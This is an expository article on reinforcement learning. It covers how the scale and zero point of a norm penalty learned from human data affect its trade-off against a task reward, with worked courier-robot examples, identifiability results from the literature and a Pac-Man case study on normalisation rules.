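# Putting learned norm penalties and task rewards on one scale

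## Adding a learned norm penalty to a task reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that operates software) learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward, a number it receives after each step. For many tasks, the reward is easy to define, such as a set number of points per parcel delivered. Norms are harder to specify because nobody can list every garden a delivery robot should keep out of or every queue it should not jump. Researchers therefore infer what counts as a violation from people's behaviour or judgements, and turn the result into a second reward function that is negative whenever the agent breaks a norm. The agent then trains on the sum of the two rewards.

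Adding a learned norm penalty to a task reward requires someone to choose the size of the penalty, a problem that neither reward has alone. Human data often show which behaviour is worse, but not how much worse in units of task reward, such as parcels. The size chosen determines how much task success offsets a violation.

### Reward, return and policy

At each step an agent is in some state (where the robot stands, what it carries), takes an action, and receives a reward as it moves to the next state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state. The total reward over an episode, say one delivery from depot to door, is the return. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives *t* steps from now by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. The return is then

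G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.90, and one a hundred steps away by about 0.37. Streets are unpredictable, so the same policy gives different returns on different days, and training aims to maximise the average return. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives this expected discounted sum as the objective of reinforcement learning, and a policy that maximises it is optimal.

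### Learning the penalty from people

One source of human data is demonstrations. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the usual problem by starting with optimal behaviour and looking for the reward function behind it. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues describe the popular maximum-entropy version in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026). This version assumes that people take a path with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so a path worth 1 more is about 2.7 times as likely. The algorithm starts with a guess at how much each feature of a path is worth, such as distance walked or steps on private land. It works out how often each feature would turn up if people followed that guess, compares this with the demonstrations, and adjusts the guess. If the simulated walkers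 cross more gardens than the real ones did, the algorithm lowers the reward for a step in a garden.

Many reward functions can pass this kind of test. Shah and colleagues point out that even a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Limited data can also lead an algorithm to infer false prohibitions. In their grid-world experiment with 20 demonstrations, an algorithm for inferring forbidden cells marked the water correctly, but also marked some ordinary cells that no demonstrator had visited.

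The other source is pairwise comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network assigns a reward to every moment and adds these up over each clip. The probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is then modelled as

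exp(reward of A) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, and chess ratings work on the same principle. A gap of 1 in predicted reward means that people should choose the higher-scoring clip about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means they should choose it about 95% of the time. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match people's answers. Meanwhile, the agent trains on the predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies new clips. Contractors took three to five seconds per question, and a whole experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

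Comparisons don't determine the level of the reward. If both clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step adds the same amount to both totals and cancels out. The reward's scale is not firmly determined either. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) calls it arbitrary and resets it during training to a standard deviation of 0.05, a figure found by experiment. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains that the formula sets the scale by assuming a fixed noise level, meaning how often people's choices depart from what their reward function favours. The penalty is therefore measured relative to the noise in people's answers, not in parcels.

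### The combined objective

The usual way to train on both signals is to add them at every step:

total reward = task reward + *w* × norm penalty

The norm penalty is zero or negative, and *w* is the weight. In the simplest case, the penalty is a fixed negative number for each violation, as in the hand-written version in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022). A learned penalty can vary between violations, but the arithmetic is the same.

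The scale of a reward function is the positive factor that multiplies all its values. Its zero point is the value it gives to neutral, compliant behaviour, which is zero in a clean penalty. The exchange rate is the amount of task reward that offsets one violation. If compliance scores zero, the exchange rate is the penalty's weight times the size of the penalty for one violation.

Doubling either the penalty's weight or its scale doubles the task reward needed to offset a given norm violation. Readers therefore learn almost nothing from a reported weight of 1 unless the designer also reports the penalty's scale.

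### The courier and the garden

Suppose a courier robot earns a reward of 10 for delivering by the long route and 14 for taking a shortcut through a private garden, with the extra 4 for time saved. Taking the shortcut counts as one norm violation. We leave out discounting for now.

The robot's makers learn the norm penalty from watching people who walk around the neighbourhood and never enter a garden. These people are out for a stroll and have nothing to gain from cutting through. A penalty of 1 per trespass fits what they do perfectly: staying out scores 0, going in scores −1, so the best policy is to stay out. A penalty of 10 fits equally well. (People in a hurry, who gave up something of known worth to keep out, would have revealed more.)

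Now add the task reward.

| Learned penalty | Weight | Exchange rate | Long route | Shortcut | Robot takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 13 | shortcut |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 4 | long route |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 9 | long route |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 10 | 11 | shortcut |

With a weight of 1, the robot with the penalty of 1 trespasses and the robot with the penalty of 10 doesn't, although both penalties were learned from the same people and explain them equally well. The robot's choice switches at an exchange rate of 4, where 14 minus the exchange rate equals 10.

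The robot walks through the garden at every exchange rate below 4, so raising the rate from 0.1 to 3.9 doesn't change its behaviour. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) warns more generally that the relation between weights and outcomes may be far from linear, so a designer who sets a weight in advance is guessing at its effect. Designers usually deal with this by training the agent, looking at its behaviour, changing the weights and training again. Hayes and colleagues call this process "semi-blind" and object that it lets engineers decide a trade-off that the people who have to live with the result should decide.

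An exchange rate above 4 is only enough to protect this garden on this delivery. At 5, the robot will still cross the flowers for a rush order that adds 6 to the reward for taking the shortcut. It will also cross them on an ordinary delivery if it gives even odds that the owner allows couriers through, because the expected penalty is then 2.5, less than the 4 it gains from the shortcut. Discounting also changes the figures. With γ = 0.99 and the reward arriving ten steps after the trespass, an exchange rate of 4 at the moment of trespass offsets about 4.4 of the later reward.

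Shifting the zero point of the learned norm reward can change the robot's choice even if the scale stays the same. Suppose the long route takes 20 steps and earns a task reward of 10, while the shortcut takes 12 steps and earns 14 but incurs the norm penalty. With a penalty of 1, the robot trespasses. Adding 0.5 to every step brings the totals to 20 for the long route and 19 for the shortcut, so the robot now obeys, because the longer walk collects more bonuses. With a penalty of 10, the robot obeys, but subtracting 1 from every step brings the totals to −10 and −8, so it takes the shortcut, which ends sooner. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, states that constant shifts are harmless only when episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled.

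### Why rescaling is harmless alone and matters in a sum

If the norm penalty is the agent's only reward, multiplying it by 10 multiplies the return of every policy by 10, so the ranking of policies and the optimal policy stay the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this change positive linear scaling. It is harmless because, as they also point out, ambiguity about a reward function does no damage if all the candidates that fit the data lead to the same outcome in use.

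In a sum they don't. Compare a policy that breaks the norm with one that keeps it. Let *T* be the extra task return that the violation brings and *N* the extra penalty it costs, and multiply the penalty by a scale *c*. The agent breaks the norm when

T > w × c × N.

Only the right side contains *c*. It grows with *c*, and the preferred policy changes at *c* = T / (w × N). For the courier, with a penalty of 1 and a weight of 1, this happens at *c* = 4 / (1 × 1) = 4. Multiplying both the task reward and the penalty by the same number would not change the preferred policy, because only their ratio matters.

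Checking the learned penalty by itself will not catch the problem, because the penalty of 1 and the penalty of 10 both rank trespassing below staying out.

The word "harmless" applies to an agent that finds the best policy. Ibarz and colleagues report that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, is very sensitive to reward scale in practice, so they took care over their 0.05. The scale affects whether training is stable, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

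### The same choice in published systems

For *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) built a text game much like the courier's problem. The player is a superhero who must stop a bank robbery, either by a short path that includes beating an informant and shooting the robbers, or by a longer one that includes doing the informant a favour and talking the robbers into surrender. An agent trained on task reward alone learned to favour the short path. Al Nahian and colleagues warn that the agent can still favour it if the norm reward is badly weighted, and that sums of rewards on different scales are hard to tune.

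Two of Al Nahian and colleagues' agents multiply the task reward by a score from a classifier that learned good and bad conduct from a children's comic, and none of their agents add the two. Multiplying removes the scale problem, because rescaling the norm score rescales the whole product, but an action that earns no task reward then gets no norm signal either. That may be part of why, in one of the games, the multiplying agents almost never stopped to help anyone. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the norm reward was too small to make up for the lost task reward.

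A high exchange rate can also fail, by leading the agent to avoid the task. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer in a simulated café whose regulars follow an arbitrary hidden rule. The newcomer earns 10 for each of two goals and loses 20 per violation, 5 per collision and 0.1 per step. Li and colleagues set these values by hand, and one violation cancels the reward for both goals. They trained a small neural network for each of 50 norms, with and without the violation and collision penalties. Without them, the networks completed every goal in the café. With them, task success fell to 10.7%, while the share of episodes with both goals met and no violation rose only from 6.7% to 8.0%. The penalised agents spent over half their steps waiting. Because the comparison removes both penalties together, it doesn't show which one lowered success more. The inequality above also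 describes an agent that knows which actions are violations, and these agents had mostly failed to learn that. Standing still for a full training episode lost them only 20, the same as one violation.

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) defines a similar reward for language-model agents: 1 for completing the task, minus λ for each action that breaks a policy. It doesn't tune λ, because training uses only whether a run had any violations. But training also ranks a clean run above one with violations on the same task. If it does so even when the clean run fails and the other succeeds, the rule amounts to setting λ above 1.

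### Five views on choosing the size

Some researchers subtract each reward's mean and divide by its standard deviation before taking a weighted sum, as *JudgePanel* (2026) does for a model that grades answers. Others would hold a vote that gives the task and the norm equal influence over the policy, regardless of the size of their rewards. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) asks a person to compare whole runs of the agent and infers the weights from the replies. Those who give the norm priority use task reward only to choose between options that do equally well on the norm, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) keeps separate value estimates for the task and for compliance. Others set a limit, such as the cost budgets that Shah and colleagues mention, so that the courier earns as much task reward as it can while keeping its trespasses under a fixed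 number.

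## What human data reveal about the size of a reward

The five views differ over how to choose the penalty's size, but that choice is free only to the extent that human data leave it open. How much the data determine depends on their kind. They are often said to determine a reward function "only up to scale", meaning up to a positive multiple. Some data determine more than this, because people's mistakes carry information about size, while other data leave several things unknown besides the scale.

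### Matching the data to the use

Skalse and colleagues handle both cases in one framework. They sort all possible reward functions for an environment into groups called equivalence classes. Two reward functions are in the same class if they would lead to exactly the same data of a given kind, such as demonstrations by people who always act in the best way. Even an unlimited supply of that kind of data can't distinguish between reward functions in the same class.

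Each use of a reward function also sorts reward functions into groups. When the use is computing an optimal policy, two reward functions belong to the same group if they have the same optimal policies. The data are good enough for a use if every group formed by the data lies inside a single group formed by the use. If a group formed by the data overlaps two groups formed by the use, the agent's behaviour depends on something arbitrary, such as the algorithm's starting guess.

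Every use of a reward function has its own groups, including adding a norm penalty to a task reward. Finding the groups for this use requires four kinds of change to a reward function.

### Four ways to change a reward function

Potential shaping assigns each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. For example, a robot might get a small bonus for each step towards the door and a matching deduction for each step away. Along any path, the discounted additions cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every policy starts from the same state, so all their returns shift by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

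Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same. Suppose the owner sees half of all trespasses. A penalty of 1 for every trespass then has the same average as a penalty of 2 for each trespass the owner sees and 0 for each one the owner misses.

Positive scaling is the multiplication by a positive number met in the previous section.

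An optimality-preserving transformation is any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal in every state. Formally, one picks a new value ψ(s) for each state s. An action's expected new reward plus γ times the expected ψ of the next state must then equal ψ(s) if the action was optimal before, and be less than ψ(s), by any amount, if it was not.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of shaping, redistribution and scaling. Two reward functions have the same optimal policies exactly when they differ by an optimality-preserving transformation, which is a much wider class because it can change the ranking of suboptimal policies.

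### What each kind of data fixes

Skalse and colleagues work out the groups for the main kinds of human data. "Noisily rational" people take better actions more often, with probabilities that follow an exponential formula like those in the previous section.

| Human data, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Is the scale known? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal behaviour | anything that keeps the same actions optimal | no |
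| Noisily rational behaviour, noise level known | shaping and redistribution | yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips | scaling, and in some environments other changes that keep single-step rewards in order | no |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length, noise level known | none | yes |
| Choices between lotteries over whole runs | scaling, and shaping with the same potential at every starting state | no |

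(The table leaves out changes to the reward for steps that nobody can take.)

Of these sources, optimal behaviour reveals the least about the size of a reward. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, describe a diner who values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a bad vegetable soup at −1. She always eats the muffin, which shows that she likes it best but not that she likes the cake almost as much and dislikes the soup. A reward function with the values of cake and soup swapped would fit just as well. According to Skalse and Abate, this is normal, because in any environment with more than one state or more than two actions, some reward functions share their optimal actions and still rank policies differently. Even the table's first row assumes that demonstrators sometimes take each of the optimal actions. If they habitually favour one of several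 equally good actions, their behaviour reveals even less.

Noiseless comparisons show which outcome has the higher reward, but not how much higher. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble that is equally likely to end in a win or in a reward of −10. A person who never errs ranks the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss, whether the win is worth 11 or 9. But the gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the win is worth 11 and −0.5 if it is worth 9, so the agent should gamble only in the first case.

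Choices between lotteries would settle that case, because they reveal the ratios between penalties. If someone is indifferent between jumping a queue for certain and a one-in-three chance of trespassing, and compliance counts as zero, then trespassing is three times as bad as queue-jumping. Multiplying both penalties by ten would leave the person indifferent, so these choices don't determine the scale of the penalties.

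### Mistakes as a measure of size

We can learn more about the size of a reward from noisy comparisons than from noiseless ones, because in the Bradley-Terry model people err often when two options are close in reward and rarely when they are far apart, so the error rate measures the gap. Skalse and colleagues point out that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not have this property.

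Suppose now that the people strolling past the garden are not perfect, and that when a shortcut tempts them they stay out 90% of the time. The odds are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. In the model,

β × penalty = 2.2,

where β is the noise parameter, which is high when people rarely err. If β is 1, the penalty for trespassing is 2.2. If β is 2, it is 1.1, and if β is 0.5, it is 4.4. With a known noise level, then, people's choices do fix the scale. With an unknown one they fix only the product of the noise parameter and the reward.

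Many papers write the same formula with a temperature, 1/β, in place of β. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every difference in return, which lowers a 90% rate of correct answers to 75%. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which infers rewards from the behaviour of competing players, warns that a wrong temperature systematically biases the scale of the recovered rewards.

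Skalse and Abate prove that an algorithm built on either standard model of noisy behaviour can have the wrong noise level and still learn a reward function that ranks policies correctly. This is the only kind of error in the model that leaves the ranking intact, because it only rescales the reward. The error is harmless for an agent with a single reward function, but if the learned reward is a penalty that someone will add to a task reward, rescaling it changes how much the penalty counts relative to the task reward.

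A designer might try to learn the noise level from choices whose worth in task reward is already known. Whether the robot trespasses would then depend on how consistently people made those choices. Suppose the courier's makers watch the same people choose between two lawful routes worth 10 and 12, and the people take the better one 73% of the time. That corresponds to log-odds of 1 for a gap of 2, so β is 0.5 per unit of task reward. The penalty for trespassing is then 4.4, above the 4 that the shortcut brings, and with a weight of 1 the robot stays out of the garden. If the same people had taken the better route 88% of the time, β would be 1, the penalty would be 2.2, and the robot would cut through the garden.

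This calculation assumes that people are equally careful in both choices. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows why comparisons can't confirm that. It allows people to pay more attention to some pairs than to others, and to have defaults, which are leanings towards an option regardless of its reward. With defaults in the model, any reward function at all can be made to match the observed answers exactly. Without defaults, but with attention free to vary from pair to pair, any reward function that puts each pair in the right order can match them, and so only the order is left. A Bayesian prior, a larger model or more answers of the same kind can't repair this by themselves. If people think twice about gardens and hardly at all about roads, with a β of 1 for gardens and 0.5 for roads, the makers will infer a penalty of 4.4 when the true one is 2.2. (Questions that set task reward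 against a violation directly need no separate estimate of β, since the same noise affects both sides.)

The size of a penalty is also hard to estimate in practice when people seldom break the norm. The theorems assume unlimited data, and the size can be inferred only from people's errors. With β at 1, a penalty of 5 gives a 51% chance that none of a hundred tempted walkers will trespass. A penalty of 10 gives 99.5%, and a penalty of 1,000 gives practically 100%. A hundred walks without a trespass therefore rule out a small penalty but hardly distinguish between large ones, and an algorithm that simply maximises the fit would raise the penalty without end. In practice, a prior or some other term that favours small rewards prevents this, so the designer's settings determine most of the size for the norms people keep most faithfully.

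### Which ambiguities survive addition

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Suppose the learned penalty differs from the true one by shaping. Then, at each step,

task reward + *w* × (penalty + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)) = (task reward + *w* × penalty) + γ*w*Φ(s′) − *w*Φ(s).

The right side is the correct total reward plus shaping with the potential *w*Φ. Shaping the penalty therefore also shapes the total reward, and the optimal policies stay the same for every weight and every task reward. Redistribution is also harmless because it leaves each action's average penalty, and therefore its average total reward, unchanged.

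No change to the penalty other than shaping and redistribution is safe for every task. Suppose two penalties give the same optimal policies whatever task reward anyone adds to them. If the task reward exactly cancels the first weighted penalty, the first sum is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal. By assumption, every policy is also optimal under the second sum, which is *w* times the difference between the penalties. The second sum therefore ranks policies the same way as a reward of zero, and by Skalse and Abate's theorem on rankings it can differ from zero only by shaping and redistribution. So the two penalties differ only in those ways.

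These are exactly the changes that can't be detected from noisily rational behaviour with a known noise level. Such data would determine the penalty well enough for any task. Optimal behaviour, noiseless comparisons and lottery choices would not, because they don't determine the scale, and whether the courier trespasses depends on the scale.

Optimal behaviour also leaves a worse problem unresolved. For example, the courier might have a third option, a path through a playground, with task reward measured relative to the lawful route.

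| | Lawful route | Garden | Playground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Penalty A | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Penalty B | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Task reward + A | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Task reward + B | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Both penalties make the lawful route the best choice when nothing else is at stake, so the behavior of people who always take it is consistent with both. Once the task reward is added, a robot with penalty A cuts through the garden and one with penalty B cuts through the playground. Rescaling can't reconcile the penalties. They have the same mean, standard deviation and range, so a rule based only on such statistics treats them identically. A weight above 1.5 makes both robots take the lawful route, but only because the weighted penalties then exceed every available gain. Once a gain exceeds the smaller penalty, the right choice depends on which violation is less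 serious, and the demonstrations contain no information about that.

The two harmless changes are harmless only under certain conditions. Redistribution is harmless only while the odds of each outcome stay the same. The penalty of 1 for every trespass and the penalty of 2 for a trespass the owner sees were equivalent while the owner saw half of them. At night, when the owner sees one in ten, the first penalty still averages 1 per trespass, but the second averages 0.2. A robot that learned the second penalty by day would therefore trespass at night for a fifth of the gain it would need by day.

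Shaping depends on the discount factor. If people discount at γ₁ and the robot trains with γ₂, shaping at γ₁ is no longer pure shaping for the robot, because it leaves an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) at each step. Even if the discount factors differ only slightly, this extra reward can be arbitrarily large, because the data place no limit on Φ. Skalse and Abate prove in general that even a small mismatch in either the environment or the discount factor removes the guarantee. The designer therefore also has to correctly estimate or assume the strollers' discount factor.

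### The zero point

A constant added to every step also matters, because it alone changed the courier's route in the previous section. In a task that never ends, adding a constant *c* is a form of shaping, because giving every state the potential −c/(1 − γ) makes the formula add exactly *c* per step. In a task that ends, Skalse and colleagues' definition requires the potential to be zero at the end. Shaping would then add *c* at every step and a lump sum of c/(1 − γ) on arrival, to make up for the later additions of *c* that the agent no longer receives. For a constant of 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the lump sum is 50. Adding only the constant leaves out this lump sum, so it can change which policy is best.

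In a simple grid task described by Knox and colleagues, the agent loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal, so it hurries there. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, the agent earns 1 per step, and its best policy is to avoid the goal. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal this difference. In their own experiments, Knox and colleagues found that the standard preference model performed catastrophically in grid tasks of varying length unless they corrected for the problem. They suspect that it partly explains why researchers so often force every episode to the same length.

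The table's row on noisy comparisons lists no remaining ambiguity because it allows comparisons between clips of different lengths, including one step against no step at all. If a person could make that last comparison, their answer would fix the zero point. But it is hard to imagine asking a contractor to make it, and Christiano and colleagues' clips, for example, did not call for it.

Knox and colleagues propose another model, in which people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions come closer to the best available. A constant that changes which decisions are best also changes the regrets, and so affects the answers. They prove that unlimited answers of this kind are enough to learn a reward function with the correct optimal policies. That guarantee covers only the learned reward used alone, and it doesn't distinguish between penalties A and B, which have the same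 optimal policies.

For a norm penalty, a designer can at least find the score that the learned function gives ordinary lawful steps, which should carry no penalty, and subtract it from every step's score. Someone must first decide which behaviour is neutral, and subtracting one number works only if all lawful steps score about the same. If steps on quiet streets score slightly higher than steps on busy ones, the courier can still collect reward by lingering on the quiet streets.

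### Picking one reward by convention

Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Lazzati and colleagues distinguish three responses: choose one function by a rule of thumb, add constraints or further data until only one remains, or keep the whole set. Keeping the whole set represents the uncertainty most faithfully, but for walkers who never trespass, the set includes penalties of every positive size. Most researchers therefore choose one function, usually by imposing a normalisation.

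Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, assume optimal behaviour and look for a cost function, which is a reward with the sign reversed. To exclude constant costs, which fit any behaviour, they fix a total at 1. The total is roughly how much worse than optimal each possible action is, summed over all states and actions. This constraint works well for that purpose, but it would be a strange way to scale norm penalties against task rewards, because each penalty would shrink as more acts were forbidden. In a version with discrete actions, a single forbidden act would get a penalty of 1, while ten equally bad ones would get 0.1 each.

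In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) observe that data on noisy behaviour don't separately identify reward scale and temperature, so they set the temperature to 1 and state all rewards in the resulting units. They also fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy, for instance by giving one reference action a reward of zero. With both choices made, exactly one reward function fits the behaviour.

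The garden example shows what the two steps do. In a single choice where people stay out 90% of the time, the logarithms of the two probabilities, −0.1 for staying out and −2.3 for going in, already form a reward function that explains the behaviour. If staying out is the reference action, the rewards become 0 and −2.2. If the two rewards must average zero instead, they become 1.1 and −1.1. Changing the reference policy moves the zero point, but the gap stays at 2.2 because the temperature is still 1. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that differences in value between policies don't depend on the second step if the environment and the discount factor stay the same. These differences do depend on the first step, because they are measured in units of the noise in people's choices.

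The normalised reward equals the true reward only if the true reward satisfies the constraint. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume this for every person whose reward they infer, and give everyone a noise coefficient of 1. Two commuters with identical values, one of them twice as erratic, would then get rewards that differ by a factor of two. This is harmless for predicting how the same commuters would re-route if a train line closed, which is the paper's purpose, because each commuter would be just as erratic in the new situation. But a robot that adds the learned reward to a task reward doesn't reproduce the commuter's noise, so the factor of two stays in the learned reward with nothing to offset it.

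*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of this work and its older counterpart in economics, explains that only some "what if" predictions depend on the restrictions a researcher imposes. A prediction of what someone with a learned norm reward would do for a given amount of task reward is one that does. The survey also reports that observing people in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. That would remove the ambiguity from shaping, but people's choices would still depend on reward only through its ratio to the noise.

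Other normalisations have the same limit. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which infers how much weight a user gives to each of several reward functions, requires the weights to sum to 1. That sum is a convention, because the user's choices determine only the ratios between the weights. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* instead supplements comparisons with judgements of whether a single response clears each of two thresholds. Once both thresholds have numerical values, the judgements determine the level and spread of the reward, much as the freezing and boiling points of water determine a temperature scale. The unit still depends on those two values, so it will match the unit of the task reward only if whoever assigns them knows what the thresholds are worth in parcels.

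## Setting the scale from the numbers in the reward function

When human data don't determine the size of a penalty, a designer can still compute it with a fixed rule, such as scaling the learned reward until its largest value matches the largest value in the task reward. Such a rule uses only the numbers in the two reward functions, or the returns an agent has already collected.

### The case for a fixed rule

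The best argument for a fixed rule is that the unit of a learned penalty is usually an accident, as with the courier's penalties of 1 and 10. Dividing each penalty by its own size turns both into 1. The same works for any measure of size that doubles when the reward doubles, because for every positive number *c*

*c* × reward / size(*c* × reward) = reward / size(reward).

Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors on different samples of people's answers and normalised each predictor before averaging them. Without that step, a predictor whose outputs happened to be ten times larger would have counted ten times as much.

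Normalising can also protect the training itself. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* considers standard policy-gradient learning, which makes actions more likely when high returns follow them. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that if the algorithm subtracts the mean return and divides by the standard deviation, then multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes nothing. (The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length.)

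A fixed rule also takes little effort to apply and is easy to check. Anyone with the published numbers can repeat the calculation or try another rule, which is harder to do when an engineer found the weight by trial and error.

### Pac-Man and the ghosts

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, used such a rule to teach a Pac-Man agent not to eat ghosts. The agent earns 10 points for each of the 97 dots in the maze and another 500 for clearing them all. It loses 1 point per step, and 500 if a ghost catches it, which ends the game. Two capsules in the maze briefly make the ghosts "scared" and slow, and the agent then earns 200 points for each ghost it eats. The highest possible score is about 2,170, or 1,370 without eating ghosts. Noothigattu and colleagues forbade eating ghosts, but the agent had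 to learn this from examples.

Noothigattu and colleagues generated synthetic examples with a demonstrator trained on the game's own rewards plus a penalty of 1,000 per ghost. To imitate human error, they made the demonstrator take a random action 3% of the time. They then gave 100 demonstrations to an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004).

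That algorithm describes each policy by how often it brings about certain events, here eating a dot, winning, eating a ghost and losing. It starts with a random policy and searches for event weights that make the demonstrator outscore every policy found so far by the widest possible margin. It then trains a new policy on those weights and repeats the search until the margin is almost zero. Doubling all the weights would double the margin, so the algorithm caps the sum of their squares at 1. The squares of the Pac-Man weights do sum to 1. Their overall size therefore comes from the algorithm, and the demonstrations influence only their proportions. Abbeel and Ng add that the algorithm may not recover the true reward function, because their guarantee covers only how well the resulting policy performs.

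Noothigattu and colleagues brought the learned weights up to the size of the game's rewards by matching the L1 norms of the two sets. The L1 norm of a list of numbers is the sum of their absolute values. It is 1,210 for the game's rewards and about 1.26 for the learned weights, so an exact match would require multiplying each learned weight by about 958.

| Event | Game reward | Learned weight | Learned weight × 958 |
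| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eating a dot | 10 | 0.00284 | 2.7 |
| Winning | 500 | 0.05507 | 53 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | −0.97059 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −0.23434 | −225 |

A policy trained only on the rescaled reward averaged 1,269 points over 100 games and ate 0.03 ghosts per game, while a policy trained only on the game reward averaged 1,676 points. *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), a shorter account of the same study, explains that people who are good at showing how to respect a norm may be poor guides to earning points, so the agent shouldn't always follow the constrained policy.

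Noothigattu and colleagues could have added the two rewards and trained a single agent on the sum. They chose instead to keep both policies and let a bandit, a simple algorithm that learns which of a few options pays best, pick one of them at every step. The bandit's only information about the game was the distance to the nearest scared ghost. After each step it received

λ × (learned reward + γ × future value under the constrained policy) + (1 − λ) × (game reward + γ × future value under the game policy),

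where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user sets. One advantage of this design is that an observer can always tell which policy is in control. At moderate values of λ, the bandit followed the game policy until Pac-Man swallowed a capsule, switched to the constrained policy while any ghost was scared, and then switched back.

The agent's behaviour changed abruptly with λ. It ate many ghosts when λ was at most 0.215 and almost none when λ was above 0.22. Matching the norms therefore only determined where on the λ scale the switch occurred. The user still had to decide how much a ghost should count by choosing a λ above or below the switch. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that future work might learn λ from demonstrations.

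The learned reward also combines the norm penalty with rewards for dots and wins and a penalty for losing. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that mixing the game's rewards with moral penalties leaves no principled basis for calling the agent's behaviour moral. Because all four weights contribute to the L1 norm, the penalty for a ghost also depends on how much weight the algorithm gives to losing. If it had put all the weight on ghosts, the same rule would have produced a penalty of 1,210.

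### Three sizes for one penalty

Besides the L1 norm, size can be measured by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares), which is about 735 for the game and 1 for the learned weights, or by the largest absolute value, which is 500 for the game and 0.97 for the learned weights. All three remove the arbitrary unit of the learned reward, and the demonstrations give no reason to prefer one over the others.

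Suppose that Pac-Man is next to a scared ghost and that only the next step counts. Eating the ghost brings (1 − λ) × 200 from the game reward and costs λ × *P*, where *P* is the rescaled penalty. The two are equal when

λ = 200 / (200 + *P*).

| Measure matched | Penalty for a ghost | Break-even λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 norm | 930 | 0.18 |
| L2 norm | 713 | 0.22 |
| Largest value | 500 | 0.29 |

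The L2 figure is almost exactly at the observed tipping point, but this is a coincidence. The study matched L1 norms, for which the calculation gives 0.18. The calculation also leaves out the future values in the bandit's formula, so we can't expect it to predict the tipping point.

The observed threshold can still be used to estimate the effect of a different norm. Rescaling the learned reward rescales its future value by the same factor, so the bandit's preference depends on that factor times λ / (1 − λ). If rescaling has no other effect on the bandit's learning, the threshold would have moved from about 0.22 under the L1 rule to between 0.26 and 0.27 with matched L2 norms, and to about 0.34 with matched largest values. With λ at 0.25, Pac-Man would spare the ghosts under the L1 rule and eat them under the other two.

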